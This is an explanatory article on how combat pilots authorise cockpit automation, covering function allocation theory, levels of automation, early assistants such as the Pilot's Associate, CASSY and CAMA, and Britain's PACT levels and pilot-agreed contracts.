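# Pilot authorisation of cockpit automation: how tasks are shared between aircrew and computers in combat aircraft, crewed and unmanned

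## Why a pilot might share tasks with a computer

Pilot authorisation of cockpit automation lets a combat pilot decide which tasks a computer may carry out, how far it may go with each, and when its share may grow or shrink. It is studied as part of function allocation, the division of tasks between people and machines. British, American, German and French programmes worked on computer assistants of this kind mainly in the 1990s and early 2000s. They began with crewed aircraft, and the same ideas were later applied to unmanned combat air vehicles (UCAVs), which carry weapons but have no crew on board. The most fully developed scheme is Britain's PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks), in which the pilot agrees the terms before the flight.

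### The workload of a single-seat pilot

The designers of these systems mostly had in mind a pilot alone in a fast jet, close to the ground, over defended territory. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a paper by Taylor, Brown and Dickson for a military symposium in April 2002, describes about a minute of such a flight. The aircraft has attacked an airfield and is heading home at 450 knots, 100 to 300 feet above the ground, with the pilot flying by hand. A receiver picks up the radar of a surface-to-air missile battery. Nine seconds later a missile is in flight, the dispenser for chaff (metallic strips that confuse radar) has failed, and the pilot is looking down, trying to restart it. A voice counts off the last six seconds to impact. He survives that missile, but a second one explodes close by. Forty seconds after the first warning he has a fuel leak, followed by a pressurisation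 failure that keeps him below 20,000 feet, and twenty seconds after that he must choose a route to another airfield.

At 450 knots the aircraft covers about 230 metres every second, so it flies nearly a mile at low level during the countdown. Taylor and colleagues made the mission too hard for an unaided pilot. It therefore illustrates the problem they wanted to solve, but does not show how often real pilots face it.

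What a pilot can attend to changes within seconds, and a division of work fixed at the design stage cannot adjust to that. If releasing chaff is always the pilot's job, nobody does it while he is busy with something else. If it is always the computer's, the computer may use the last of the chaff when the route home still crosses another missile zone, and the pilot has no say. In the story, the pilot interrupts an automatic evasive turn five seconds before impact and flies his own, yet a minute later he is so absorbed in the map that he misses a loss of height.

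### Three rules for dividing the work

Engineers have long tended to automate whatever the technology allows and leave the rest to people. *Function Allocation Myths, Process and Emerging Methods* describes a more deliberate version of this approach, in which designers ask whether full automation is mandatory and whether it is achievable, and divide up the tasks only if at least one answer is no. But as the University of the Bundeswehr Munich explains in describing its work on cockpit assistants, conventional automation leaves people with the most demanding mental work: understanding the situation, making decisions and planning what to do next. For example, an autopilot that holds a heading doesn't help a pilot with a leaking fuel tank choose a route.

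A second rule compares the strengths of people and machines. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on research for air traffic control, in which he and nine co-authors listed 11 ways in which people or machines had the advantage. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the original list, which is paraphrased below.

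| People appeared better at | Machines of the day appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
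| Inductive reasoning | Highly complex operations, with many things going on at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts and his co-authors admitted that they could not foresee what machines engineers would build, and some of their list is now out of date, most obviously on pattern recognition. Their warning that people are poor at monitoring automatic equipment for long periods, and their suggestion that machines should more often monitor people, have held up better. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review which found that practitioners still relied on the list, or on variants of it, more than on any other technique.

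Another objection to the list comes from the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who reject the assumption that a designer can give a person's task to a machine and leave everything else as it was. They argue that the new machine changes the person's job and creates new weaknesses. A pilot who no longer handles his own countermeasures, for instance, may be slow to notice that they have failed. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory because it captures the main regularity of automation, that machines take over the functions they perform better, simply and across many fields. That seems right as an account of decisions engineers have already made. The list is much less useful to someone building a cockpit, because whether the pilot or the computer is better at releasing chaff depends on what the pilot is doing at that moment.

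Under the third rule, which its advocates call complementarity, designers make the pilot and the computer support each other rather than treating them as competitors. For example, a computer might work out the direction and timing of an evasive turn while the pilot flies it and watches for a hill or a gap in the terrain that the computer has not allowed for. This rule comes closest to what the cockpit programmes later attempted, but it is also the vaguest of the three, because an engineer cannot work out from "support each other" what to build.

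### Changing the division in flight

William Rouse, an American systems engineer whom de Winter and Dodou quote, recalled that frustration with lists of what people and computers each do well led to a simple idea. Either could do many tasks acceptably, so those tasks need not be assigned permanently to one or the other. Under dynamic function allocation, the division of tasks between them can change during the flight.

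In adaptive automation, the computer starts a change in how tasks are shared. Taylor and colleagues describe a case in which the computer detects that the aircraft is drifting from its expected path while the pilot looks down at a display, and it raises the ground-collision system from giving advice to offering to act. In adaptable automation, the pilot starts the change, handing over jamming or chaff with a spoken command or a switch on the throttle or stick, and taking it back the same way.

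Adaptable automation makes the pilot manage the computer as well as the aircraft, and he will most want to hand over work when he has the least attention to spare for doing so. He must also notice that he needs help, which a disoriented pilot may not do. Adaptive automation spares him these tasks, but the computer may misjudge the moment, and a change he didn't ask for gives him one more thing to work out. Taylor and colleagues argue that automation is more predictable when pilots choose its level. Their compromise lets the computer start a change, but only under rules that the pilot accepted on the ground.

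The timing of automation matters a good deal, at least in the laboratory. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn tested it in an experiment reported in *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, edited by Scerbo and Mouloua (1999). Twenty-four pilots spent an hour on a simplified flight task, in which they tracked a moving target by hand, managed fuel, and watched an automatic engine system for failures. Tracking was hard for the first 20 minutes, easy for the next 20 and hard again for the last 20, to imitate take-off, cruise and landing. One group of eight had an altitude hold during the hard phases, which left them only one dimension to track, and did the engine task by hand for part of the easy phase. A second group had the same two changes at the wrong times, and a third had neither.

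The well-timed group did better than the others on all three tasks and reported a lower workload. They also caught more failures of the engine automation, and kept this advantage after the engine task had gone back to the computer. The badly timed group did not differ significantly from the pilots who had no help. However, the well-timed group had the altitude hold in two phases out of three and the badly timed group in only one, so the groups differed in the amount of help as well as its timing. The experimenters also fixed the schedule beforehand, so they did not test whether a computer can find a good moment to help.

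Outside research, fixed task assignments have persisted. *Adaptive Automation and the Third Pilot*, a chapter on airliner cockpits, describes automation that still relies on explicit, static assignments and does not account for the state of the crew. However, a 2022 US patent application, with Saeideh Samani as first inventor, covers a system that would reallocate tasks between a pilot and an autonomous system if the pilot became distracted or incapacitated. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) examines how to reallocate tasks in mixed groups of people and autonomous agents, starting with a simulation of four agents in a maze.

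### Authority and the levels of automation

So far "who does the task" has covered both authority, the right to decide, approve or stop an action, and performance, the job of carrying it out. A pilot can leave every release of chaff to the computer and keep the right to forbid it. Conversely, where a flight control system limits how hard an aircraft may manoeuvre, the pilot does the flying but the computer has final authority over those limits. Taylor and colleagues found it essential for the pilot to keep authority over critical functions while delegating their performance, and most of what is distinctive in the British work follows from separating the two.

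The scale that most engineers reach for runs the two together. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were writing about remotely operated underwater vehicles when they set out ten levels of automation, that is, steps from the person doing everything to the computer doing everything. In the compact wording that later became standard they are:

| Level | What the computer does |
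|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
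| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The computer does exactly the same work at levels 5 and 6, and only the authority differs. At level 5, called action by consent, the computer acts only if the person approves. At level 6, called action by exception, it acts unless the person stops it in time. If a pilot with six seconds left is looking at a broken dispenser and does nothing, the computer releases chaff at level 6 but not at level 5.

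Two systems that both count as "level 4" on a single scale of automation may work quite differently. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and lets the designer set a level for each. A missile-warning system could search for launches and rank the threats with no human involvement, recommend a turn, and leave the pilot to fly it. Sheridan remarked in the same year that people had taken the original levels more seriously than he expected.

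A designer cannot tell from either version which level to pick. According to Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, people with too little automation are overloaded with routine work under time pressure and decide inconsistently. Too much automation causes their skills to fade, and they lose track of what is happening and take longer to diagnose a fault and step in. Both problems appeared in an early trial in which military personnel matched missiles to missions. The participants generally agreed that a detailed display with simple filtering gave them too much work. They also felt that a graphical display, with a search algorithm to narrow the choices, left out detail they needed to understand the problem.

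### Situation awareness

Those users lacked situation awareness, which the American engineer Mica Endsley defined as perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Each step builds on the one before. The pilot in the story has to notice the warning, understand that it means a missile and not merely a search radar, and foresee where the missile will be when he turns. Taylor and colleagues cite a study of aviation errors in which the majority arose at the first step, because someone failed to detect information or misperceived it.

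The concept explains much of the interest in intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) begins by observing that designers had usually given a task entirely to either the person or the machine. On this argument, intermediate levels keep the person involved enough to know what is happening and to step in if the machine fails.

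Awareness is harder to measure than to define. In one common method, the experimenter interrupts a simulation and asks the operator about the situation. Cummings and colleagues note unresolved concerns that the questions may disturb the task and that people who expect them may behave differently. Operators' ratings of their own awareness reflect how they judge themselves more than what they know. Researchers also disagree about how closely awareness tracks performance, so a cockpit aid that improves one does not necessarily improve the other.

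### From cockpit assistants to unmanned aircraft

The American Pilot's Associate, the first large programme to build a computer assistant for fighter pilots, began in 1986. The US Army pursued a helicopter counterpart, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, during the 1990s. In the same decade, German researchers developed CASSY for civil aircraft and then CAMA for military ones. France had the Copilote Électronique. Britain's Cognitive Cockpit, the project that produced PACT, ran for three years and held its final demonstration at Farnborough on 23 March 2001.

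By then attention was already moving to unmanned aircraft. In April 2002, Taylor and colleagues told their symposium that awareness might matter even more to the pilot of an unmanned aircraft, who sits far from it and partly outside the control loop. Boeing's X-45A, an American UCAV demonstrator, first flew a month later. The US Air Force now uses the name collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) for its armed drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. The first two prototypes flew in August and October 2025.

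## The first computer assistants for combat pilots

In April 1987, representatives of the US Air Force presented a paper on future cockpits in London and Swansea. Part of it dealt with sharing work between the pilot and an "electronic crewmember", a computer that would do some of a second crew member's work. Both audiences asked whether the pilot would always be in charge, whether a person and a computer were really a team, and why the aircraft needed a pilot at all. According to Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), these questions helped lead to a workshop in 1988 and a second at Ingolstadt in 1990. A third followed at Cambridge in 1994. At these meetings, engineers from the United States, Britain, Germany and France described their computer assistants, and aircrew said what they would accept.

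### The Pilot's Associate

The US Air Force set up its Pilot's Associate programme in 1985 with the rule that the pilot is in charge. The rule mattered because the computer was to have so much power. Taylor and Reising's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1995), the proceedings of the Cambridge workshop, includes a paper by John Zenyuh and three colleagues that grew out of work on the programme. The paper describes an assistant for a single-seat aircraft that could rearrange the displays, watch for the pilot's errors, propose plans, and carry out almost any action or procedure for him.

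Having to approve everything such a computer does gives the pilot extra work, so the designers also required that the assistant save him more effort than he spent controlling it. Controlling it meant telling it what was going on, checking its proposals, and working out why it had done something he didn't expect. Much existing automation took a lot of effort to use. As Gerlach and Onken point out in the same proceedings, a flight management computer could calculate a route, but only after the pilot had collected the data, judged the situation and entered the result.

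Taylor, Brown and Dickson's 2002 paper describes how the Pilot's Associate divided up the work. The scheme had seven "operational relationships" between pilot and computer, running from "pilot must perform" to "performed automatically". Choosing among seven settings for every task in mid-flight would take a good deal of effort, and the designers built the relationships into modes that the pilot could select as a whole: Inactive, Standby, Advisor, Assistant and Associate. (The paper counts four modes but names these five, perhaps because an inactive assistant gives no help.)

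A mode built this way can give the computer different authority over different tasks, which a single level on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale cannot do. The computer might retune a radio automatically, for example, while the pilot keeps control of weapons release. But selecting a mode changes the computer's authority over many tasks at once, and the pilot has to remember what each mode covers. PACT, the later British scheme, lets the pilot set the level for each task separately.

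Christopher Miller and Victor Riley of Honeywell, who also wrote for the Cambridge workshop, credit the programme with producing a working associate for a single pilot, though it left open how much the pilot would gain. They thought it would be impossible to field one general-purpose associate that gave substantial help, because pilots' preferences and units' procedures varied too much. Any version that entered service would have to be easy to modify, yet gathering and revising the knowledge it ran on was extremely expensive.

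### Inferring what the crew means to do

Zenyuh and colleagues noticed that experienced crews in two-seat tactical aircraft might speak to each other only once every 10 or 15 seconds. Each crew member apparently understood what the other was doing well enough to act without asking. A pilot who has to explain his intentions to a computer is doing work that a human colleague would not require, so the builders of associates tried to have the computer infer those intentions.

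The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate was a five-year, $80 million programme for a two-seat attack and scout helicopter. Helicopter crews follow fixed sequences of actions less closely than fighter pilots do, because they can slow down, hover and change the order of their tasks. Miller and Riley therefore put more weight on the crew's goals than on such sequences. A goal is more general than the plan that serves it, and they expected the computer to identify goals more easily.

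*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes the Cockpit Information Manager, the part of the system that deals with the crew. It starts with the mission plan, represented as a network of tasks, each with conditions for starting and finishing. During the flight, the computer checks these conditions against the pilots' actions and the state of the aircraft and the battlefield to keep a list of the tasks under way. Another component, the Crew Intent Estimator, revises the list when the crew departs from the plan. For example, if soldiers fire rifles at the helicopter and no sensor detects them, the pilot may swerve, swing a weapon round and make a radio call. These actions match a stored template for "actions on contact", the drill for meeting an unexpected enemy, so the computer adds that task to the list.

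The new task changes what the crew sees. On the way to the target, the map shows a wide area with routes and navigation points. On contact with the enemy, the computer narrows the map to the area around the threat, removes most of the navigation symbols and shows the range of the enemy's weapons. If the crew decides to attack, a weapons page may replace the flight page on one of the copilot's displays. The computer places the pop-up window explaining a recommended firing position where it covers the fewest important symbols.

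The design also covered how tasks were divided between the crew and the computer. For example, the pilots might authorise in advance three ways of reporting a sighted enemy: the copilot does it, the computer does it with the copilot's final approval, or the computer does it alone. The computer would choose only among the options they had allowed, and they could mark one as strongly preferred. It then estimated the resulting workload and scored the whole cockpit layout, penalising it if it left out information the crew needed or departed from what they expected. If time permitted, the computer looked for a layout with a better score.

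The computer could guess wrong, so each pilot had four small buttons on the instrument panel. They showed in words the computer's guesses at the current phase of the mission and the most important task for the pilot, the copilot and the computer itself. A pilot could press a button to correct a wrong guess.

The system was one of the few early assistants to be tested in a controlled comparison. In February and March 1998, four crews of two flew it in Boeing's simulator at Mesa, Arizona. The pilots had averaged nearly 11 hours of training in the simulator and 14 hours in the classroom. Each crew flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of an hour to an hour and a half, half of them with the associate and half without. Both versions of the cockpit had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment, and the experimenters varied which version a crew flew first in the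 full missions.

The pilots' average score on a standard workload questionnaire was 46 with the associate and 57 without it, a statistically significant difference. Their ratings of time pressure fell from 62 to 46 and of effort from 63 to 49. They also rated themselves more effective at four kinds of mission, by just over half a point on a five-point scale. On the workload questionnaire, however, their ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly. Miller suggests that they may have judged themselves against what they should have achieved with the equipment they had.

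The pilots said the computer "frequently" recognised contact with the enemy when it should. They rated how often it switched to the contact drill when they meant to carry on past the threat as between "seldom" and "now and then". Three of the four display functions averaged at least 3.5 out of 5, the score the experimenters had set as satisfactory. The main faults were unpredictable window positions, crude control of the map, and deliberate attacks wrongly identified as surprise contacts. Most pilots valued the four buttons, but some complained of too little training with them. All eight pilots could switch off any of the functions but left them all on throughout the full missions.

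The workload results are encouraging, but they come from only eight pilots, who knew which version they were flying. The statistical test treated them as eight separate cases although they flew as four crews. Miller reported the pilots' opinions before the analysis of their performance was finished. More importantly, the simulator omitted task allocation for lack of time and money, and it inferred the crew's intent only for contact with the enemy. The pilots were therefore judging a computer that rearranged their displays but did not take over tasks or hand them back. The Army planned to begin flight demonstrations in July 1998, after engineers had dealt with the three main faults.

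### Warning the crew: CASSY and CAMA

The German assistants also compared what the crew did with what the computer expected, but mainly to catch mistakes. Reiner Onken's group at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich worked from two requirements. The assistant must first direct the crew's attention to the most urgent task. If the crew is still overloaded, it must turn the situation into one they can handle normally. The order matters because, on this view, a computer that takes over work without a correct picture of the situation may efficiently carry out the wrong task.

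CASSY, the civil version, began with a complete flight plan that the crew had accepted or changed. One module used the plan, the pilots' handbooks and air traffic rules to work out what a pilot should be doing at each point, with tolerances for height, speed, heading and the aircraft's systems. It adjusted these expectations to the individual pilot's habits, and a second module compared them with what the aircraft was doing. When a value fell outside its tolerance, the second module checked whether the pilot's behaviour matched a stored pattern for a deliberate change, such as going round a thunderstorm or breaking off a landing. If it did, CASSY revised the flight plan. Otherwise it treated the deviation as an error and gave a warning, usually by synthetic voice.

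The method depends on the stored patterns. The computer will warn a pilot who does something sensible that the designers did not foresee. It may also treat a mistake as intended if the mistake looks like a known manoeuvre, and plan accordingly.

In June 1994 the group flew CASSY for 11 hours in a research aircraft belonging to the German aerospace centre. Two pilots flew from Braunschweig to the busy airports of Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hanover, broke off the approach at each, and returned. Lufthansa pilots observed and sometimes acted as second pilot. Gerlach and Onken report that CASSY worked every air traffic control instruction into the flight plan, faster than existing flight management systems could. It detected errors, including some that the pilots made on purpose, and its false warnings were infrequent and never critical. The pilots found the warnings justified and often used speech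 for complicated inputs, such as setting a radio frequency by naming the station. But the paper gives no figures for errors or false warnings, and the group flew no matching flights without CASSY. The trial showed that CASSY could work in real traffic, which a simulator could not have shown, but not whether crews made fewer mistakes with it.

CAMA applied the approach to military transport aircraft, whose crews fly part of a mission in ordinary controlled airspace and part at low level past enemy missiles. Its terrain module continuously calculated the paths the aircraft could fly, from the tightest level turn to the steepest straight climb, and compared them with a digital terrain map. If the ground blocked some of these paths, the module either warned the crew to act immediately or started searching for a new route, depending on the urgency. Another planner took a few seconds to find a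 low-level route that reduced exposure to missiles, which the crew could accept, change or reject. In the early design, CAMA could intervene only if the crew ordered it to.

Ten German Air Force transport pilots tested CAMA in a simulator in November 1997 and May 1998, each flying a full mission three times. The experimenters added bad weather, crossing traffic, moving missile sites and late changes of destination. In *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions*, Lenz and Onken (2000) say the pilots judged that CAMA increased safety, efficiency and their chances of survival. The pilots gave these opinions just after using the system, and they flew no missions without it for comparison. In March 2000 experienced air force pilots flew with CAMA in the same research aircraft that had carried CASSY. Lenz and Onken call these flights successful but give no figures.

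### British and French assistants

Britain's first attempt was the Mission Management Aid, a five-year project that the Ministry of Defence's research establishment and several avionics companies began in 1988. Its designers wrote down the questions a pilot has to answer about position, time, fuel and enemy defences, and turned them into rules. For instance, the computer calculated the speed needed to reach the next waypoint on time. If the aircraft couldn't fly that fast, the computer warned the pilot. Otherwise, it checked whether flying at that speed would use up the fuel reserved for combat.

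Nine aircrew tried the system in a simulated attack on a power station in the Harz mountains. The computer suggested some actions and took others itself. When the attack was put back by three minutes, it suggested flying a circle to lose the time, and when the terrain-based navigation system deteriorated, it suggested flying higher. It armed the weapons automatically near the target and released chaff and flares without asking. The aircrew largely agreed on how useful the aid would be. They were most uneasy about the tasks for which a busy pilot most needs help. They worried about how well it would perform some critical tasks, including defensive measures and automatic weapon aiming, and about making it responsible for the aircraft's position and electronic defences.

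France's defence procurement agency started the Copilote Électronique in 1986, aiming to put such a system into combat aircraft by about 2010. In 1994 it began a three-year phase to simulate strike and escort missions in the Rafale fighter, on the ground and with no strict requirement to run in real time. Studies of how reconnaissance pilots think had produced some design rules. The assistant should help the pilot look ahead, because pilots anticipate events while most aids designed by engineers only react to them. It should also offer a plan the pilot has time to understand rather than a better one that he does not. The Cambridge paper on the project reports no trial of the assistant itself.

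### Trust and the "prime directives"

Workshop participants repeatedly discussed whether pilots would trust these systems. According to Wright Laboratory, by 1990 one paper had offered a mathematical model relating the accuracy of person, machine and system to the pilot's trust. The participants expected that pilots would have to adapt to the computer for now, since no artificial intelligence of the day really learned. A British Tornado pilot who had arrived sceptical said at the end that he could see real value in an assistant that guided him home when he was short of fuel after an attack.

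The aircrew at Cambridge did not object to an electronic crewmember, as long as it gave them no surprises and they were always in charge. They also wanted to help design it from the earliest possible stage. Two of the six discussion groups recommended introducing the computer in steps, and one of them suggested starting with a program that monitored the health of the aircraft's systems. Trust could then grow with experience, as it does between human crew members over many missions. The same group thought there had been little progress since 1990. These were the opinions of invited specialists and aircrew, not experimental findings.

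Two participants, Seeman of McDonnell Douglas and Metzler of the US Army, thought such caution was the problem. They argued that people in battle notice what fits their expectations and are too reluctant to draw firm conclusions. Designers should therefore start by having the person and the computer work together on tasks that involve interpreting masses of data and predicting events, with the computer doing the larger share. People should resist their reluctance to take risks until the computer's predictions were shown to be unrealistic. Seeman and Metzler relied on experiments from the 1960s in which mathematical methods made predictions with greater certainty than people did. But greater certainty does not necessarily mean greater accuracy, and in a cockpit, a computer that makes wrong predictions with high certainty may do more harm than a hesitant pilot.

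Pilots can also trust a machine too much. Riley ran four experiments with a computer game in which people did two tasks at once and could hand one of them to automation. Students soon went back to manual control when the automation failed, but more than a third of airline pilots kept using it throughout the failures. Workload did not affect whether people relied on the automation. If that holds in a fighter, designers cannot assume that overload will make a pilot hand over work.

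An engineer cannot directly program a reasonable demand such as "no surprises". Zenyuh and colleagues tried to turn such demands into rules for when a computer may act. They called these rules principles of interaction, and Taylor and Reising compare them to "prime directives". Interviews with pilots produced several: the pilot can override the assistant at any time and switch off all or part of it, the assistant monitors the pilot and not the other way round, and the assistant never seizes control.

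Everybody agreed with these principles, but they were too general to program, and some referred to a pilot's stress or mental workload, which the computer could not observe. Zenyuh and colleagues had found psychological models of the pilot ineffective for this purpose, and pilots told them they would more readily accept help based on things they could see for themselves. The solution was to tie each rule to a definite situation. Instead of "reduce the pilot's workload", a rule might be "on final approach, the landing gear should be down". The computer can check this and alert the pilot if the gear is still up, without knowing why he forgot.

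A prototype called the Hazard Monitor applied the method. Pilots must change their altimeter setting as they climb or descend through a certain height, which is 18,000 feet in the United States and 6,000 feet in parts of Europe. The monitor checks the setting from take-off to landing and may intervene at points 500 feet above and below that height, so a pilot can learn exactly when to expect it.

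The rule against seizing control was harder to define precisely. Zenyuh and colleagues first added an exception for saving the pilot's life, then limited it to cases where the aircraft is about to hit the ground and recovery would exceed "the physical and cognitive abilities of the pilot". The computer can measure the aircraft's path easily enough, but to judge those abilities it needs the kind of hidden information about the pilot that the method was supposed to avoid. Later designers have nevertheless tried to estimate it. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes an associate in a helicopter simulator that changes how much it helps according to the crew's present and expected workload.

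## How a pilot authorises a task: the PACT levels

Pilots wanted an assistant that never seized control, but engineers had struggled to turn that wish into rules a computer could follow. In Britain's Cognitive Cockpit project, the pilot set most of these rules himself before take-off. For each task the computer could help with, such as jamming a radar or finding a new route, he used a set of levels called PACT to choose how much the computer was allowed to do and when its share of the work could change.

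### The six levels

The table below paraphrases the scheme as Taylor and colleagues set it out in 2002.

| Level | What the computer may do | What the pilot may do | What the pilot hears or sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, Automatic | Decide and act by itself | Interrupt it | Whether the function is on or off, and any failure; details of performance only if he needs them |
| 4, Direct support | Advise an action and carry it out unless the pilot revokes it | Revoke the action | A report of the action, and a warning if it fails |
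| 3, In support | Advise, and act if the pilot authorises it | Accept the advice and authorise the action | Advice beforehand, a report afterwards, and a warning if the action fails |
| 2, Advisory | Advise | Accept the advice | Advice beforehand |
| 1, At call | Advise if the pilot asks | Everything | Advice, when he asks for it |
| 0, Commanded | Nothing | Everything | No messages; he can see how his own work is going |

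At level 2 the pilot carries out any advice he accepts, whereas at level 3 the computer carries it out once he accepts. PACT levels 3 and 4 correspond to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. PACT has no equivalent of the top levels of that scale, where the computer chooses whether to inform the person or ignores him altogether. Even at PACT level 5, the pilot can interrupt the computer.

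The designers grouped the levels into three modes (commanded, assisted and automatic) so that a pilot under pressure would have less to remember. Levels 1 to 4 belong to the assisted mode. Their names come from the Army's categories of support, which the designers expected military users to find familiar. Air force pilots may not know these categories, and the ordinary meanings of the words don't show that "direct support" is stronger than "in support".

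The right-hand column shows that the pilot gets the most messages at level 3, so if he raises a task from level 2 to save himself work, he has to take in a report as well as the advice. The column lists no advance notice at level 4, although a pilot cannot revoke an action that he learns about only afterwards. In the project's demonstration, the computer did announce level 4 actions beforehand.

### The contract

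Aircrew who defend an area together call an agreement about what each of them will do a "contract", and Taylor and colleagues borrowed the word for the agreement between pilot and computer. A PACT contract sets a task's default level, lists the other levels the task may move to, and states what triggers a move. The pilot can step in or change the level, so contracts bind only the computer, although the paper calls them binding agreements.

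A pilot or his squadron could set a level in four ways:

- The pilot could keep a standing set of preferred defaults.
- He could choose a level while planning the flight. In the demonstration mission, for example, he had put route-finding on the way home at level 2, so the computer could propose routes but not fly them.
- He could change a level in the air, probably with switches on the throttle and stick, a touch screen or a spoken command.
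- The computer could change it under a rule that he had already agreed. The next section deals with what triggers such a change.

The standing defaults matter because no pilot will work through every possible setting for dozens of tasks before every flight. Any of the six levels can be a task's default, and for each default there are 32 ways to permit or forbid the other five levels. That makes 192 combinations per task, not counting triggers. In practice, a pilot would probably start from a standard set and change a few. He could also set the level of a whole group of related tasks at once.

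The resulting level is hard to track even on paper. In the account of the mission, the computer fires flares at level 5 during the first missile attack, but a later passage gives the planned level for flares on the flight home as 3. Perhaps a rule had raised the level, but none appears in the account. A pilot unsure of the level would have to ask the computer or look at its display.

The great advantage of a contract is that the pilot makes his decisions on the ground, where he has time to think. If the computer later takes over some jamming, he already knows the terms. Taylor and colleagues describe the computer as following "provably correct pilot agreed plans", though their paper contains no proof. An engineer might well prove that the software keeps to a contract, but not that the contract suits the many situations in combat that nobody foresaw when the pilot agreed to it.

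### A contract for releasing chaff

One of the project's displays showed each task as a small box containing the task's name, its default level, and arrows for the levels to which it could rise or fall. Levels that the contract ruled out appeared in reversed colours, and the operator could call up the detailed conditions.

The worked example is the release of chaff. The default is level 5, so the computer releases chaff on its own when it detects a threat. Once less than 30% of the supply remains, the level may drop to 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1. At level 4 the computer would announce each release and give the pilot a chance to stop it. At level 2 it would recommend a release and leave the pilot to make it. At level 0 the pilot would handle the task alone.

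The 30% threshold can give the pilot a say before the computer uses up the last of the chaff. But it permits three different levels, so the computer needs a further condition to choose among them.

The paper does not explain why levels 3 and 1 are unavailable. Ruling out level 3 is useful because the pilot never has to remember whether a message about chaff is an offer that needs his acceptance or an announcement that he can ignore.

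In the demonstration mission, chaff was one of five tasks the computer handled in quick succession when a missile radar appeared. It offered to jam the radar (level 3), recommended a turn to put the radar on the aircraft's beam (level 2), and dropped from level 5 to level 4 for chaff. It then offered to release a small flying decoy (level 3) and was to stop the jamming by itself (level 5). A single setting for the whole aircraft could not reproduce this mix of levels.

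Squadron Leader Phil O'Dell, a Royal Air Force test pilot, flew this sequence repeatedly in the demonstration. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the levels are intuitive and easily controlled. O'Dell's flights show that one expert could operate the scheme, but the paper reports no measurements of how easily other pilots learned it and no comparison with a cockpit without it.

### When silence becomes consent

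Level 3 is action by consent and level 4 is action by exception, so the two differ only in what happens if the pilot does not respond. In the demonstration, he has a short time to answer each message. If he does not answer, the computer lets the offer to jam lapse (level 3) but releases the chaff (level 4).

The messages helped him somewhat to tell these cases apart. "Option jam" meant that the computer would jam if he approved, while "About to chaff" meant that it was going to release chaff. The wording distinguished levels 2 and 3 less clearly, because "option" was also used for actions that the computer would not perform, such as "Option beam right", a turn that he had to fly himself.

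Two schemes from 2001 by DARPA, the US defence research agency, have four levels each. Both keep the step from consent to exception but drop some of the other steps.

| What the computer does | PACT | One DARPA scheme | The other DARPA scheme | If the person stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts by itself | 5, Automatic | Automate | Autonomous | It acts |
| Acts unless stopped | 4, Direct support | Exception | Veto | It acts when the time runs out |
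| Acts only with approval | 3, In support | Consent | Permissive | It does not act |
| Only advises | 2, Advisory; 1, At call | No separate level | No separate level | It does not act |
| Leaves the task to the person | 0, Commanded | Manual | Manual | It does not act |

The DARPA schemes differ from each other mainly in their vocabulary. "Permissive" is the least suitable term, because a new reader might think that the computer can act freely, when it must get permission. "Veto" and "consent" are better labels than PACT's, since they describe what the person has to do. PACT's separate levels for advice are useful in a cockpit, though, because a pilot can act on advice by hand. For an operator on the ground, approving a turn and commanding it may be the same mouse click.

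Whether silence should count as consent depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the computer's advice is right with probability *p*, and the pilot will not answer whichever level is in force. At level 3 the computer does nothing. That is a mistake if the advice was right, and the missed action costs *M*, so the expected cost is *pM*. At level 4 the computer acts. That is a mistake if the advice was wrong, and the wrong action costs *W*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. Level 4 is therefore better only if

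(1 − *p*)*W* < *pM*.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the advice is right nine times in ten and a missed action does 10 units of harm. If the pilot stays silent at level 3, the expected harm is 0.9 × 10 = 9 units. If a wrong action does 50 units of harm, silence at level 4 has an expected harm of 0.1 × 50 = 5 units, so level 4 is better. If a wrong action does 200 units, the expected harm at level 4 is 20 units, so level 3 is better. The two levels break even when a wrong action does 90 units of harm. At 200 units, the advice would have to be right more than 95% of the time for level 4 to be better.

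The chaff contract fits this reasoning. Wasting a bundle matters little when the dispenser is full and more when it is nearly empty, so *W* rises as the supply runs down and the case for asking the pilot gets stronger. *W* can be enormous when the task is firing a weapon. In 2003, for example, crews of American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft. A computer whose advice is right 99% of the time could still be too unreliable to fire weapons at level 4.

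The calculation applies only to a pilot who would be silent at either level. If he is paying attention, he can approve good advice at level 3 or let it pass at level 4, with the same result. The choice of level matters most for the messages he misses, so it ought to depend on how busy he is likely to be when messages arrive. Nobody planning a mission knows *p*, *M* or *W* precisely, but the inequality shows that to justify action by exception, the designer has to know how bad the computer's rare mistakes would be as well as how reliable it is.

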